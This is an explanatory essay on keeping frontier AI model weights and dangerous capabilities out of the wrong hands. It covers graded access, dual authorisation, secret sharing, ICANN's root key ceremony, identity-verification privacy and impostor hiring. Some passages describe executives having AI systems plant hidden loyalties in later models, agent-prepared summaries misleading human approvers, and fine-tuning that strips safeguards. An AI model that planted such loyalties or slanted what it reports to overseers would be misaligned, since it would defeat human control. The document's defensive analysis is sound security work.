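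For a weak model, the developer encourages as many defenders as possible to use it. For a stronger one, it selects users and gives them different amounts of access. For the most dangerous, it gives access only to a few organisations. It chooses them by how much damage an attack on them would do to others, and by whether they can use the model while keeping it from people who would misuse it. The maker of a widely used operating system would do well on both criteria.

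An applicant explains who she is, what she wants to do and, for more sensitive access, which of her colleagues will take part. The developer then confirms that her organisation legally exists, examines the organisation's security practices and may run background checks on the named staff. Approval can expire after a set period or when a particular project ends, such as repairing one piece of software.

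An independent body could accredit cybersecurity experts, and developers could accept its judgement instead of making this decision themselves. This would help most when the applicant competes with the developer, which might have a commercial reason to refuse. It would also help researchers who have no large employer to vouch for them, provided the body could assess them fairly.

Login requirements become stricter as models become more dangerous. A hardware key is enough for moderately risky models, while the riskiest might be available only from secured terminals in a guarded building. Users of those terminals would work under physical restrictions much like a weight custodian's, but they still could not copy or change the weights. A developer or government could also deny all customers access to the model, run test attacks for them, and share only the results.

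Graded access mainly disadvantages organisations that are easy to attack and badly defended. Schools, hospitals and water utilities often have few security staff, so they would score poorly on any test of whether they can handle a dangerous model safely. Supporters of differential access answer that developers should give priority to software makers and security firms whose work protects many such organisations at once. That is sensible, but a hospital with old or unusual systems may get little from it. Restricting defenders is also risky because attackers may steal or build a comparable model while the defenders wait for approval.

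Monitoring can also put a defender's clients at risk, because her requests may describe unrepaired flaws in their networks, which is information an attacker would want. The developer could reduce this risk by recording only the volume and timing of requests and the pattern of logins, but misuse would then be harder to recognise.

### Outside evaluators

Accounts work less well for the outside organisations that test models for dangerous behaviour, because some tests require something close to custody of the weights. Hurel and colleagues describe the resulting stalemate, in which developers restrict access because they fear for their security, which leaves evaluators without the information they need to test properly.

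They propose an access–risk matrix to help the two sides negotiate. It lists six types of access, from sending queries to reaching the model's internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. Against each, it rates the severity of seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
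- access that persists

A developer and an evaluator can look up the access a test requires and the risks that come with it, then agree on controls. Hurel and colleagues sort the controls into technical, procedural and contractual measures, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. The principles behind these controls include giving people only the access their task needs, ending it on time and assuming that somebody will break in.

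Graded access is more useful than a single rule for all evaluators. A tester who sends ordinary queries for a week mainly needs a well-protected account that closes at the end of the week. If the developer hands over the weights, closing an account no longer ends the evaluator's access, so the evaluator's staff should go through the same vetting as the developer's own custodians.

The severity ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative and expect to change. They developed the matrix in three workshops in late 2025, drawing on 39 experts in total, some of them from frontier developers. Google supported the project. The matrix leaves out government regulators and law enforcement, so it does not cover how a developer should check an official who asks for the same access.

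### Checking people who buy computing power

A developer can verify only the people who ask it for access. Someone who trains a dangerous model independently doesn't need an account with OpenAI or Anthropic, so neither company can stop them by closing one. But training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, and whoever supplies it could ask customers to identify themselves.

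*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes know-your-customer checks on buyers of computing power in a plan for halting dangerous training runs worldwide. One co-author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. The plan would also track advanced chips from the factory onwards, confirm their location after a sale and keep a global register. The paper compares checks before a sale to income tax that an employer withholds from wages, because both prevent a violation instead of punishing it later. A cloud company that rents out chips could apply the same check before it accepts a large order.

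Such a rule needs a threshold, or suppliers would have to investigate every small business that rents a server. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that proposals often set it at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a training run, or at a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for a group of connected chips. At full speed, a group of that capacity would reach the training threshold in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Real training runs would take longer because they don't keep chips at full speed, but a supplier would still have to identify the customer before the work began.

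A fixed computing threshold weakens over time because better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise it regularly, using tests of what newer models can do with a given amount of computing. A customer could also split a training run among several suppliers and stay below the threshold at each one. Only a shared register would be likely to reveal this.

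These checks are poorly suited to catching someone who has stolen a finished model. The thief only has to run it, so their order for computing power could look like an ordinary business's.

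## The case for dividing control so that no single person suffices

Vetting a custodian and verifying a customer both end in a decision to trust somebody. Some security designers think no check on a person is good enough for control over model weights, since a planted agent may pass it and an honest engineer may later give in to blackmail. They would divide control among several people so that no custodian can act alone.

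Splitting control still requires identity proofing. If one person enrols under two names, that person holds both halves of the control that the company believes it has divided. Proofing has to show that the custodians are different people, which is easier than showing that each of them is trustworthy.

### Two people for one action

The SL5 draft applies this idea to rooms and to commands. Requiring two people to be present in a room at all times makes it hard for either to walk off with a disk, but the second person may not understand what the first is typing. Under dual authorisation, the system refuses to run a command until two authorised people approve it. They can be in different cities, so this rule doesn't prevent the theft of a disk, and a developer needs both rules.

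Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to list the commands that need two approvals, but want the list to emphasize operations involving the protected models or the cryptographic keys that guard them. They use divided control partly to make up for the limits of private vetting.

The draft allows two ways of enforcing the rule. One is a workflow, software that collects approvals and then releases the command. An administrator who can edit that software or its list of approvers may be able to get around it. The other is split-knowledge cryptography, in which no single person has the whole key, so even an administrator can't use it without the other pieces.

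### Cutting a key into pieces

A developer can encrypt the weights and divide the short key that decrypts them. Cutting the key in half would be a poor method, because each holder would have only half the digits left to guess, and the developer would lose the key if either holder lost their half.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. It turns a key into n shares, of which any k rebuild the key, while k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. To let any three of five custodians act, the software draws a parabola whose value at x = 0 is the secret, and gives each custodian one other point on the curve.

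Suppose the secret is 5. The software picks two random numbers, here 4 and 3, and forms

f(x) = 5 + 4x + 3x²

It then calculates a share for each custodian, keeping only the remainder after division by 17.

| Custodian (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 4x + 3x² | 12 | 25 | 44 | 69 | 100 |
| Share (remainder after dividing by 17) | 12 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 15 |

The software hands out the shares and deletes the formula. If custodians 1, 2 and 3 later meet, they can use a rule that holds for every parabola:

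f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 36 − 24 + 10 = 22

Dividing 22 by 17 leaves 5, the secret. Any other three custodians would use different multipliers and get the same answer.

Custodians 1 and 2 can calculate only 36 − 24 = 12. The secret is 12 plus the third share, minus 17 if the total is 17 or more. But the third share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each one gives a different secret, so the two custodians know no more about the secret than someone with no shares. A real scheme replaces 17 with a prime number dozens of digits long, which makes guessing hopeless.

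Secret sharing has two limits. The shares have to be combined before anyone can use the key, and whoever controls the machine where that happens could keep a copy of the whole key. Secret sharing also protects the weights only while they are encrypted, and a model has to be decrypted somewhere to be trained or to answer questions. It therefore protects a stored backup much better than a model in daily use. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that decrypt the weights only inside the chip, but they acknowledge that current commercial chips fall short of what SL5 requires.

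### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The best-documented example of divided control protects the domain name system, the worldwide directory that turns names such as example.org into network addresses. Computers use digital signatures to check that entries are genuine, and the chain of signatures leads back to one root key. Anyone who could secretly use that key could make false entries appear genuine. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages the key through an affiliate that performs the IANA functions.

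The private half of the key stays inside hardware security modules. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by a volunteer who takes part, describes these as tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. ICANN keeps them at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California.

Staff can't activate the devices by themselves in normal operation. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside volunteers, called Crypto Officers, to take part. They must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root directory. Each site has its own seven. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names them, and those for Culpeper come from Australia, Sweden, the Czech Republic, the United States, Zimbabwe,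 Chile and Sri Lanka.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), a version that IANA has since updated, sets out what happens on the day:

1. An administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together, since neither may go in alone. One safe holds the devices and the other holds the officers' smartcards. A different employee knows the combination to each safe, and both need an escort to reach the room.
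2. Each officer's card is in a deposit box that takes two keys. The administrator has one, and the officer has brought the other.
3. Three officers' cards go into the device one after another, and three officers have to stay for as long as it is active.
4. The group checks the file it is about to sign. A Verisign representative whom the participants know may read out the file's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. Otherwise the software traces the file back to the previous request.
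5. The device signs the file, and staff shut it down.

The current policy sets the PIN on every smartcard to 11223344 and publishes it. The designers evidently rely on the boxes, the witnesses and the difficulty of getting three strangers' cards into one room, rather than on the PIN.

Seven more volunteers each hold one share of the key that encrypts the backups. Five shares are enough to rebuild the key, so this part of the system uses secret sharing in the strict sense. Because the encrypted backups stay in safes at the two sites, five dishonest volunteers would still have to break in. Each volunteer must prove every year that they still have their share.

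ICANN usually holds four ceremonies a year. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* covers the one in Culpeper on 12 November 2026, which was scheduled for four and a half hours and produced signatures for the first quarter of 2027. Anyone can download the annotated script, the computer logs and footage from three cameras.

An AI developer could adopt much of this for its backups, but less for daily work. ICANN uses the root key only a few times a year, to sign one narrow kind of file, while a developer's staff and machines use the weights all day. ICANN can also replace a root key it no longer trusts, but a developer has no comparable remedy for a stolen model.

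### What splitting does to the odds

The case for dividing control is partly arithmetic. Suppose an adversary has a 1% chance of controlling any given custodian, and the company has a 90% chance of reaching that custodian when it needs to. Suppose also that each custodian's corruption or absence is independent of the others'. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published real rates for weight custodians.

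| Who must approve | Chance that an adversary controls enough people | Chance that the company can reach enough people |
|---|---|---|
| One named custodian | 1% | 90% |
| Any one of ten | 9.6% | over 99.99% |
| Two of two | 0.01% | 81% |
| Any two of ten | 0.43% | over 99.99% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 99.1% |

If each person independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that both members of a fixed pair are corrupt is 0.01%. If any three of five people must approve, there are ten possible trios, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being entirely corrupt, so the risk is about 0.001%. The three-of-five rule also makes delays less likely, because work can continue when two people are unavailable. If each person is available 90% of the time, a fixed pair can act only 81% of the time.

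The number of custodians who can approve an action matters as much as the number of approvals required. If any two of ten custodians can approve an action, the risk is about 43 times what it would be with a fixed pair, because an adversary can use any two he compromises. This is still far safer than letting each of the ten act alone.

Every figure in the table depends on its weakest assumption, that custodians are compromised independently. If an adversary who controls one custodian has a 10% chance of getting the second, the chance of getting both is 0.1%, ten times the figure in the table. That could easily be true of two friends on the same team, or two people whose laptops have the same flaw. Adding more people doesn't help if a single event can compromise all of them. If there is a 0.1% chance that a bug in the approval software lets an attacker forge everyone's approval, a three-of-five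 scheme also has about a 0.1% chance of failing, roughly a hundred times the independent figure. A company should therefore choose custodians from different teams, with different managers and equipment, before considering a sixth.

### Copying weights, changing a run, removing safeguards

Copying the weights is the easiest of the three powers to divide because it is a distinct event and few people ever need to do it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's thinking, which includes limiting the number of people who can access weights unilaterally. The paper notes that this requires interfaces through which researchers can do their ordinary work. The SL5 draft also puts a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media, and a company could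 handle each one much as ICANN handles a signing.

A training run is harder to protect because engineers change the code and data too often to hold a ceremony for each change. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) suggests that several people review all the code used in development and that separate teams control separate stages. One team might write the document that describes how the model should behave, another might write the software that turns this document into training data, and a third might run the training. Someone on only one of these teams would find it much harder to plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

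Once training ends, the company can calculate a fingerprint of the weights, store it in several safe places and check regularly that the weights still match it. This detects later tampering but can't reveal anything that went wrong during training, since a model sabotaged before the fingerprint was calculated will still match it.

Davidson and colleagues propose requiring several people's permission to access models without guardrails, though they would prefer that companies not train such models at all. They also point out that technical staff routinely fine-tune models, and that any fine-tuning could produce a version that ignores its original rules. A rule that covers only the official unguarded model would not cover a copy that a researcher fine-tunes. The company therefore has to require the same permission for fine-tuning or test every fine-tuned model before anyone uses it.

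Turning a safeguard off should require two people, but one person should be able to turn it back on or stop a suspicious transfer. A false alarm wastes some working time, which is much less harmful than the theft of a model.

### When the threat is the chief executive

Companies that rely on identity checks and vetting assume that an applicant may be dishonest but that the company itself is not. But Davidson and colleagues, who study how a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, regard senior executives of AI projects as the most significant insider threat to the models. An executive might already have permission to access an unguarded model, or might simply demand it. He could also have the company's AI systems build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which could pass it on to later ones.

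Identity proofing can't help when the threat is the custodians' own boss. Dual authorisation inside the company helps less than it seems to, because a boss shared by every custodian can compromise them all at once, for example by promoting one approver and dismissing the other.

Davidson and colleagues describe a speculative scenario in which AI surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyberattack, and they make no claim about how many executives would want to seize power. The weakness in internal approval doesn't depend on this scenario, since an executive can pressure the same two approvers just to launch before a competitor.

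The obvious remedy, which ICANN uses, is to give some of the shares to people the organisation doesn't employ. An AI company could require approval from an outside auditor, for example, before anyone copied the weights or removed safeguards from a powerful model. A holder with one share couldn't steal anything but could refuse to approve a request. Outside holders would need identity proofing and vetting like any other custodian, and the company would have to trust them with some knowledge of its plans. ICANN's volunteers have no contract requiring them to do their job.

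A determined leader could also abolish the arrangement, and Davidson and colleagues admit that a leader seizing power might first remove many of the protections they propose. They reply that nobody inside a company can remove government oversight unilaterally, and that some leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. The first reply is stronger. A company can change its policy if that is all that requires an outside approver, but a licence condition or a contract with a government would be harder to drop.

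### What an approval is worth when an agent prepared the action

Two-person rules date from when people prepared the actions that other people approved. Increasingly, an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) writes the code, runs the tests and drafts the summary that the approvers read. If both approvers rely on that summary, an error in it can mislead them both, and their approvals show only that they found it convincing.

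Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors, especially at machine scale and speed. For sufficiently powerful systems, they would use AI to help with oversight rather than rely purely on humans. They also treat the model as an untrusted insider. It follows that an agent using an employee's login should never count as one of the two authorised people, and that a reviewing model shouldn't be a copy of the model whose work it reviews.

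The SL5 draft addresses part of the problem by applying different rules in different environments. AI systems may write and run experiments in confined environments on the wider protected network, where code need not have passed full human review. Any code that touches the weights directly must still follow the Weight Enclave's rule on testing and signing. This reduces the amount of code people have to read, but somebody still has to understand the rest.

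The root ceremony suggests how to make approval meaningful. Participants don't have to trust the signing computer to show what it is about to sign, because they can get the file's fingerprint from a person they know over a separate channel. A matching fingerprint proves only that nobody has switched the file, not that the file is safe to sign. The ceremony works because the policy lets the key sign only one type of record, so a harmful request would be hard to disguise.

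An approval to copy a file with a specific fingerprint to a drive with a specific serial number can be clear, provided that the approvers see the details from the system that will carry out the command and not from the agent that requested it. An approval of four thousand lines of new training code is worth much less, even with five signatures. For such changes, a developer should rely more on testing and on limits to what the code can access.

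### Collusion, habit and delay

Two custodians can conspire. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that one person could write a hidden loyalty into the model and a friend could approve it in code review. NIST's note on dual authorisation, which the SL5 draft reproduces, suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people don't always work together. Rotation makes a lasting conspiracy harder, but it also enlarges the pool of custodians, and the table shows the drawbacks of a large pool. A small group that rotates, with the system choosing the second approver at random, would be a reasonable compromise. ICANN goes further and spreads the trusted roles across organisations and countries, which makes it harder for potential conspirators to find each other.

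Approving requests out of habit is probably the more common problem. An officer who attends one or two ceremonies a year has reason to pay attention, but a custodian who gets thirty requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, will start to approve them unread. If the second approver reads only one request in five, a dishonest colleague who tries once has an 80% chance of getting through. Companies can cut the number of requests by reserving dual authorisation for the few actions that nobody can undo. They can also send false requests to see who approves them.

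Any rule that requires several people causes delay. NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of such rules where safety requires an immediate response, and Davidson and colleagues accept that many of their measures would reduce productivity. ICANN postponed a ceremony due on 12 February 2020 because of a faulty safe, and Davies, in *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40*, reported on the 15th that repairs were still under way. According to The Register (2020), a locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock. ICANN had time to spare because the signatures weren't due to take effect until April, but a developer that needed to repair a model the same night would not.

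Two months later, pandemic travel restrictions hit all the volunteers together. The 99% in the table can be far off in such a case, because it assumes that people are unavailable for unrelated reasons. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) noted that only three of Culpeper's seven officers lived in the United States, and one of those couldn't make the date. Without a ceremony, the signatures would expire in July, and the board feared a widespread failure of the directory.

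During the COVID-19 pandemic, ICANN fell back on its own staff to hold a key signing ceremony. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the volunteers' secure items went separately to different employees near Los Angeles. Seven people ran the ceremony on site while the volunteers took part remotely, and the group produced nine months of signatures instead of three. Several people still had to cooperate, but they no longer came from separate organisations. The board recognised that a staff-only ceremony might weaken trust, and its plan called for an outside auditor, a live broadcast and a chance for viewers to object.

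An AI company that gives shares of control to outsiders will also need an emergency procedure, and its executives must not be able to declare the emergency by themselves. Otherwise, a chief executive could bypass the outside approver by announcing a crisis.

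## The case against making identity a condition of access

Clearances, verified accounts and divided control all require someone to collect and keep information about people's identities. Critics say that these records endanger the people in them, that whoever runs the check gains power over research, and that anyone can avoid the check by downloading a published model. Most of these critics are thinking of customers' accounts, and some of their arguments are much weaker when applied to the few people who can copy a model's weights.

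### Stolen identity documents

People can quickly change a stolen password, but not their face or date of birth. A company that verifies identities for thousands of businesses holds many records of this kind of information in one place, which makes it an attractive target for thieves.

IDScan.net, a Louisiana company, lets car-rental firms, cannabis shops and banks scan their customers' driving licences. On 1 September 2026 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a dark-web marketplace was selling scans that he had traced to the company. Three days later IDScan confirmed in an online notice that an intruder might have copied names and licence numbers from its cloud. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*, reported that the company had told search engines not to list the notice.

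The sellers advertised 153 million licences. According to *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026), IDScan told state authorities that the thieves took at least 13 to 15 million. The company's estimate is safer to quote, as a minimum, because the larger number comes from an advertisement by criminals.

IDScan kept every scan by default, and customers on its cheapest plan couldn't change the setting, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (2026). Much of the leaked data was therefore no longer useful to the businesses that had scanned it. A sample from the marketplace also included infrared and ultraviolet images, which capture the hidden security features that document readers check. Experts warned that forgers could use such images as a template for licences that fool automated checks.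 A leak at one verification company could therefore make checks at others less reliable.

Persona, which OpenAI and Anthropic use, stores ID images just as IDScan does, although Persona works from photographs that applicants take themselves and IDScan's customers scan cards at a counter. In November 2026, members of Congress sent the same letter about data security and retention to IDScan, Persona and three other firms.

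### What researchers found in Persona's code

Applicants also can't see what a verification company does with their passport. This was the main issue in a dispute that began on 16 February 2026, when three security researchers published findings from 2,456 files of Persona's code.

The files were on a test server. In *Post-incident review*, Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, said that the server held no customer data and that every visitor's browser already downloads the same code in a compressed form that is hard to read. Persona shut the server down 24 minutes after its security team learned of the post. The incident exposed code but, unlike IDScan's leak, no ID documents.

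One of the researchers, who uses the name Celeste, then exchanged ten emails with Persona's chief executive, Rick Song. Celeste published the emails in full in *the watchers, pt. 2* (2026) and marked which of Song's answers outsiders could check.

| What the researchers found | What people inferred from it | Persona's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Code that scores how closely a selfie resembles politicians and other public figures | OpenAI's users go through this comparison | The code includes every feature that any customer can buy, and OpenAI doesn't use this one |
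| Public records of a server called openai-watchlistdb, running since November 2023 | OpenAI might have a private watch list | The server compares names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions and warning lists, and stores nothing |
| Code for reporting suspicious activity to US and Canadian financial-crime agencies | OpenAI users' data goes to governments | Financial institutions file these reports with their own credentials, and Persona sends no OpenAI data |
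| A server named "onyx", like a surveillance product used by US immigration enforcement | Persona works with immigration enforcement | An employee named it after a Pokémon |

Some news reports conflated the first two columns. DL News, for example, described facial similarity scoring as a routine part of OpenAI's check. Celeste found Song's explanation of the code plausible but couldn't confirm it, because outsiders cannot see which features OpenAI has switched on. By Celeste's count, Persona did not answer nine of the researchers' eighteen questions and only partly answered another three. The unanswered questions include whether anyone tells users about the comparison with public figures, and how often the software wrongly judges a selfie to be fake.

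Song also volunteered that more than 99% of matches against sanctions lists and lists of politically exposed people are false. Twenty entries on the watch lists cause over 40% of the false matches. Someone whose details resemble one of these entries could be flagged by one company after another without learning why. Persona offers face comparison partly to clear up such mistakes, so collecting less data can mean more false matches. Song said OpenAI's watch-list check uses only three facts about a person, so it is important that someone reviews each match before OpenAI refuses anybody.

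Discord, a messaging platform that had been testing Persona, dropped it after the dispute. Anthropic adopted Persona for Claude in April, as Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reported. In November a proposed class action accused Anthropic of scanning users' faces without giving them the written notice Illinois law requires of how long it would keep the data. The allegations remain unproven, and Hanson (2026), in *Anthropic Hit With BIPA Suit Over Facial Data Disclosures*, reported that the case had moved to a federal court in California.

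### Checking people without keeping their documents

The best reply to the privacy objection is that a company can verify people without keeping their documents. It could record that a passport passed on a certain date and then delete the images. Song says that Persona schedules deletion immediately after sensitive checks such as age verification, while OpenAI's policy is to keep data for up to a year. Keeping data that long gives the company time to hear appeals and investigate fraud, but it also leaves more data for a thief to steal.

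A developer can protect its weight custodians' documents more easily, because it can inspect the documents in person without sending them to an outside firm. But the custodians' vetting files are more dangerous than a passport scan if leaked. A foreign intelligence service would learn whom to approach and how from a disclosure form that lists debts, relatives and foreign contacts. The developer should guard those files about as carefully as the weights.

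An account holder may not need to give the developer her name. Biometric Update's *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* pointed out that the IDScan leak began with people handing physical cards to clerks, a step that digital credentials are designed to make unnecessary. Personhood credentials, which researchers proposed in 2024, would let people prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are, and the same method can prove other facts.

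Suppose a professional body accredits security experts, and our security researcher wants an account with reduced safeguards. The body checks her passport and qualifications as usual. Her phone then creates a long random number, s, which it never reveals. The body signs a credential that ties s to the statement "accredited security researcher", using a technique that lets it sign s without seeing the number. The body also records that she has received a credential, so she can't get a second one.

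When she applies for the account, her phone keeps the credential and sends the developer a zero-knowledge proof. This calculation shows that she holds a credential with the right statement and a valid signature, but reveals nothing else. Each proof looks different, so the developer and the professional body couldn't use the proofs to identify her even if they compared records.

On its own, this would let her open a hundred accounts. Her phone therefore also calculates a pseudonym,

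p = H(s, developer's name)

where H is a function that always gives the same result for the same inputs but is impractical to reverse. The proof shows that the phone used the s in her credential. If she applies to the same developer again, p will be the same, and the developer will notice. Another developer would see a different p and couldn't connect the two accounts.

The body also needs a way to cancel credentials. It can make them expire every month and refuse to renew hers. Or it can hide a serial number in each credential and publish a list of cancelled numbers, and her phone proves that her credential's number isn't on the list.

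These credentials still depend on the issuer's first identity check. If someone fools the professional body with a forged passport, the credential it issues will work like any other. A holder could also lend a friend the phone that stores the credential.

Simpler credentials already exist, such as mobile driving licences that can confirm the holder is over 21 without showing an address. Some versions, however, send the same signature every time, which lets websites recognise a returning phone. The European Union released an age-verification app in 2026, but Biometric Update reported that it would get a new version after claims that people could bypass its biometric check. AI companies have been slow to accept such credentials. Anthropic refused digital and mobile IDs when it introduced its identity check, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks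 for Claude* (2026).

### Why a custodian cannot be anonymous

A pseudonym is enough for many accounts, because the developer mainly needs to know that the user is accredited and hasn't already been banned. If she misuses the model, the developer can ban her pseudonym.

The same ban would be useless against a custodian who had already copied the weights. The developer and the police would need the custodian's name. Vetting also requires a name, because investigators can't check someone's debts or foreign contacts without knowing who the person is. Anonymous credentials could show that two approvers are different people, which is all that dual authorisation requires, but they couldn't show that the two aren't married or paid by the same government.

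Accounts with access to the most dangerous capabilities are an intermediate case. A developer that catches a pseudonymous user attacking a hospital can ban her, but it can't warn other developers or tell the police who she is. The credential could include her name in encrypted form, which the professional body could decrypt only with a court order. She would lose some anonymity, but that seems fair in exchange for access to a model that can write working exploits.

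### Who decides who may do research

A researcher who wants to show that a company's model is dangerous may need that company's permission to study it. The company can refuse without a useful explanation, or grant her access and monitor what she does. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers of access, but objects that the public doesn't know who sets them, by what criteria, or how someone denied access can appeal.

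Governments can also take over a company's list. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. Earlier that month, an executive order had set up a voluntary process for the government to preview certain models before any other partner. The threshold for which models qualify is classified. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can also demand access to models, but under a published law.

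Developers may not resist such pressure very hard. RUSI argues that being a trusted partner of the US government can be commercially valuable, and that each developer currently negotiates its terms alone. A company that hopes for government contracts has little reason to defend a customer whom officials want removed.

Supporters of verification can reply that this power doesn't come from checking identities. A developer that knows nothing about its users can still withhold a capability from all of them, and a government can order it to. Anthropic responded to the June order by suspending the two models for every customer, which RUSI attributes to the difficulty of complying with the order. Reliable records of nationality might have let more people keep access, but they would also have made it easier to single out foreigners.

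The developer could publish its criteria, give written reasons for refusals and let applicants appeal to someone outside the company. RUSI also thinks a shared industry standard would help companies resist political pressure. These measures would help against arbitrary refusals by a developer, but much less against a secret government decision, because an ordinary appeals panel couldn't examine a classified threshold.

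The objection is weaker for custody of weights, because few people need the weights file for their research and employers already choose whom they hire. The main exception is outside evaluators who need to examine a model's internals, since a developer could use vetting as an excuse to exclude its critics.

### Models that anyone can download

People who can't get an account can use an open-weight model instead. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. Identity checks at OpenAI or Anthropic don't affect the people who use these models.

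In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) pointed out that an open model from DeepSeek scored higher on general benchmarks that summer, but acknowledged that those benchmarks don't measure the same thing as Anthropic's tests.

The value of checking account holders therefore depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that put the lag at about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch expected the lag to shrink. That estimate is now old, and RUSI treats figures for the lag as disputed. RUSI says some open models have come close to the best closed ones on cybersecurity benchmarks, while closed models still lead in the hardest reasoning about how to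 exploit a flaw.

Even a temporary lead for closed models over open ones is useful. If a closed model can find software flaws a year before open models can, verified defenders have a year to repair them. With a lead of only a few months, a hospital might not install the repairs in time.

The existence of weaker open models is no reason to relax checks on custodians, who could steal a closed model's weights and publish them. Doing so would immediately remove the developer's lead over open models.

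Özcan and colleagues propose a compromise between publishing weights and keeping them secret. Most models could stay open. If a frontier model passed a defined danger threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let only credentialed researchers download it. These researchers would have to meet security standards, as they do when they use dbGaP or the UK Biobank, two large collections of biomedical data. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

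Verified downloads would make every approved researcher responsible for securing the weights, often at a university with much weaker security than the developer's. Meta tried something similar with LLaMA in 2023, and the weights ended up on BitTorrent. The risk grows quickly with the number of copies. If 200 researchers each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the risk is a reason for developers to reserve verified downloads for models whose release they could tolerate, and to use sandboxes for the rest.

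Özcan and colleagues hope that better watermarking and tracing will eventually make wider release safer. If each researcher's copy carried a hidden mark, a developer that had verified the recipients' identities could tell whose copy had leaked, which might make researchers more careful.

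## Can checks tell an impostor from the person named?

A hidden mark in a leaked copy of a model leads to a name, which helps only if it belongs to the person who received the copy. It may not, for several reasons. An applicant may have enrolled under a false identity, using forged papers or someone else's. Someone may have passed the check under their own name and then let another person use their access. A thief may have stolen the login credential after a sound check. Or a person or an AI system may have accepted a claimed identity without checking it.

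The best public evidence on false and lent identities comes from cases of North Koreans who take remote IT jobs abroad under other people's names and send most of their pay to the regime. Most seem to want wages more than secrets, but a spy who wanted model weights would have to get past the same kinds of hiring checks.

### How many employers hired the wrong person

In April 2026 a federal judge sentenced two New Jersey men to nine years and nearly eight years in prison. According to the US Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, they had helped North Korean workers use the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies, many in the Fortune 500. To make the workers appear to be in the United States, accomplices kept the companies' laptops in their own homes, which investigators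 call laptop farms.

In November 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from four Americans and a Ukrainian who sold stolen identities. It announced charges against 14 more people in October 2026, according to The National Law Review's *DOJ Makes Progress in Dismantling N. Korean IT Worker Fraud* (2026).

| Case | US companies deceived | Revenue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey scheme | Over 100 | Over $5 million | Two men in prison; eight other defendants at large |
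| Four Americans and a Ukrainian | Over 136 | Over $2.2 million | Guilty pleas |
| October 2026 charges | Over 70 | Over $3 million | Unproven |

The amounts in this table total only about $10 million over several years, even if none of the money is counted twice. FOX 4's *FBI raids Texas 'laptop farms' helping North Korea fund nuclear weapons* quoted a federal prosecutor who cited a US Treasury estimate of more than $800 million for 2024 alone. That estimate may include work for employers outside the United States, but the gap suggests that prosecutors have reached only a small part of the trade.

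None of these counts gives the rate at which hiring checks fail, because nobody knows how many impostors the same companies turned away. Counts of seized equipment can also overstate how many companies were deceived. In September 2026 FBI agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and took 187 devices. The FBI said each laptop potentially represented one deceived company (North Texas e-News, *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network*, 2026), but the 187 devices also included equipment for controlling the laptops remotely, so the number of companies is probably lower.

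The case closest to an AI developer comes from the New Jersey scheme. For about ten weeks in early 2024, somebody overseas had access to the files of a California defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. The stolen data included technical information covered by US arms-export controls. The Justice Department does not mention model weights, and the contractor is not known as a developer of frontier models. But an impostor got onto its network even though a company that handles controlled military data has strong legal reasons to know who its staff are.

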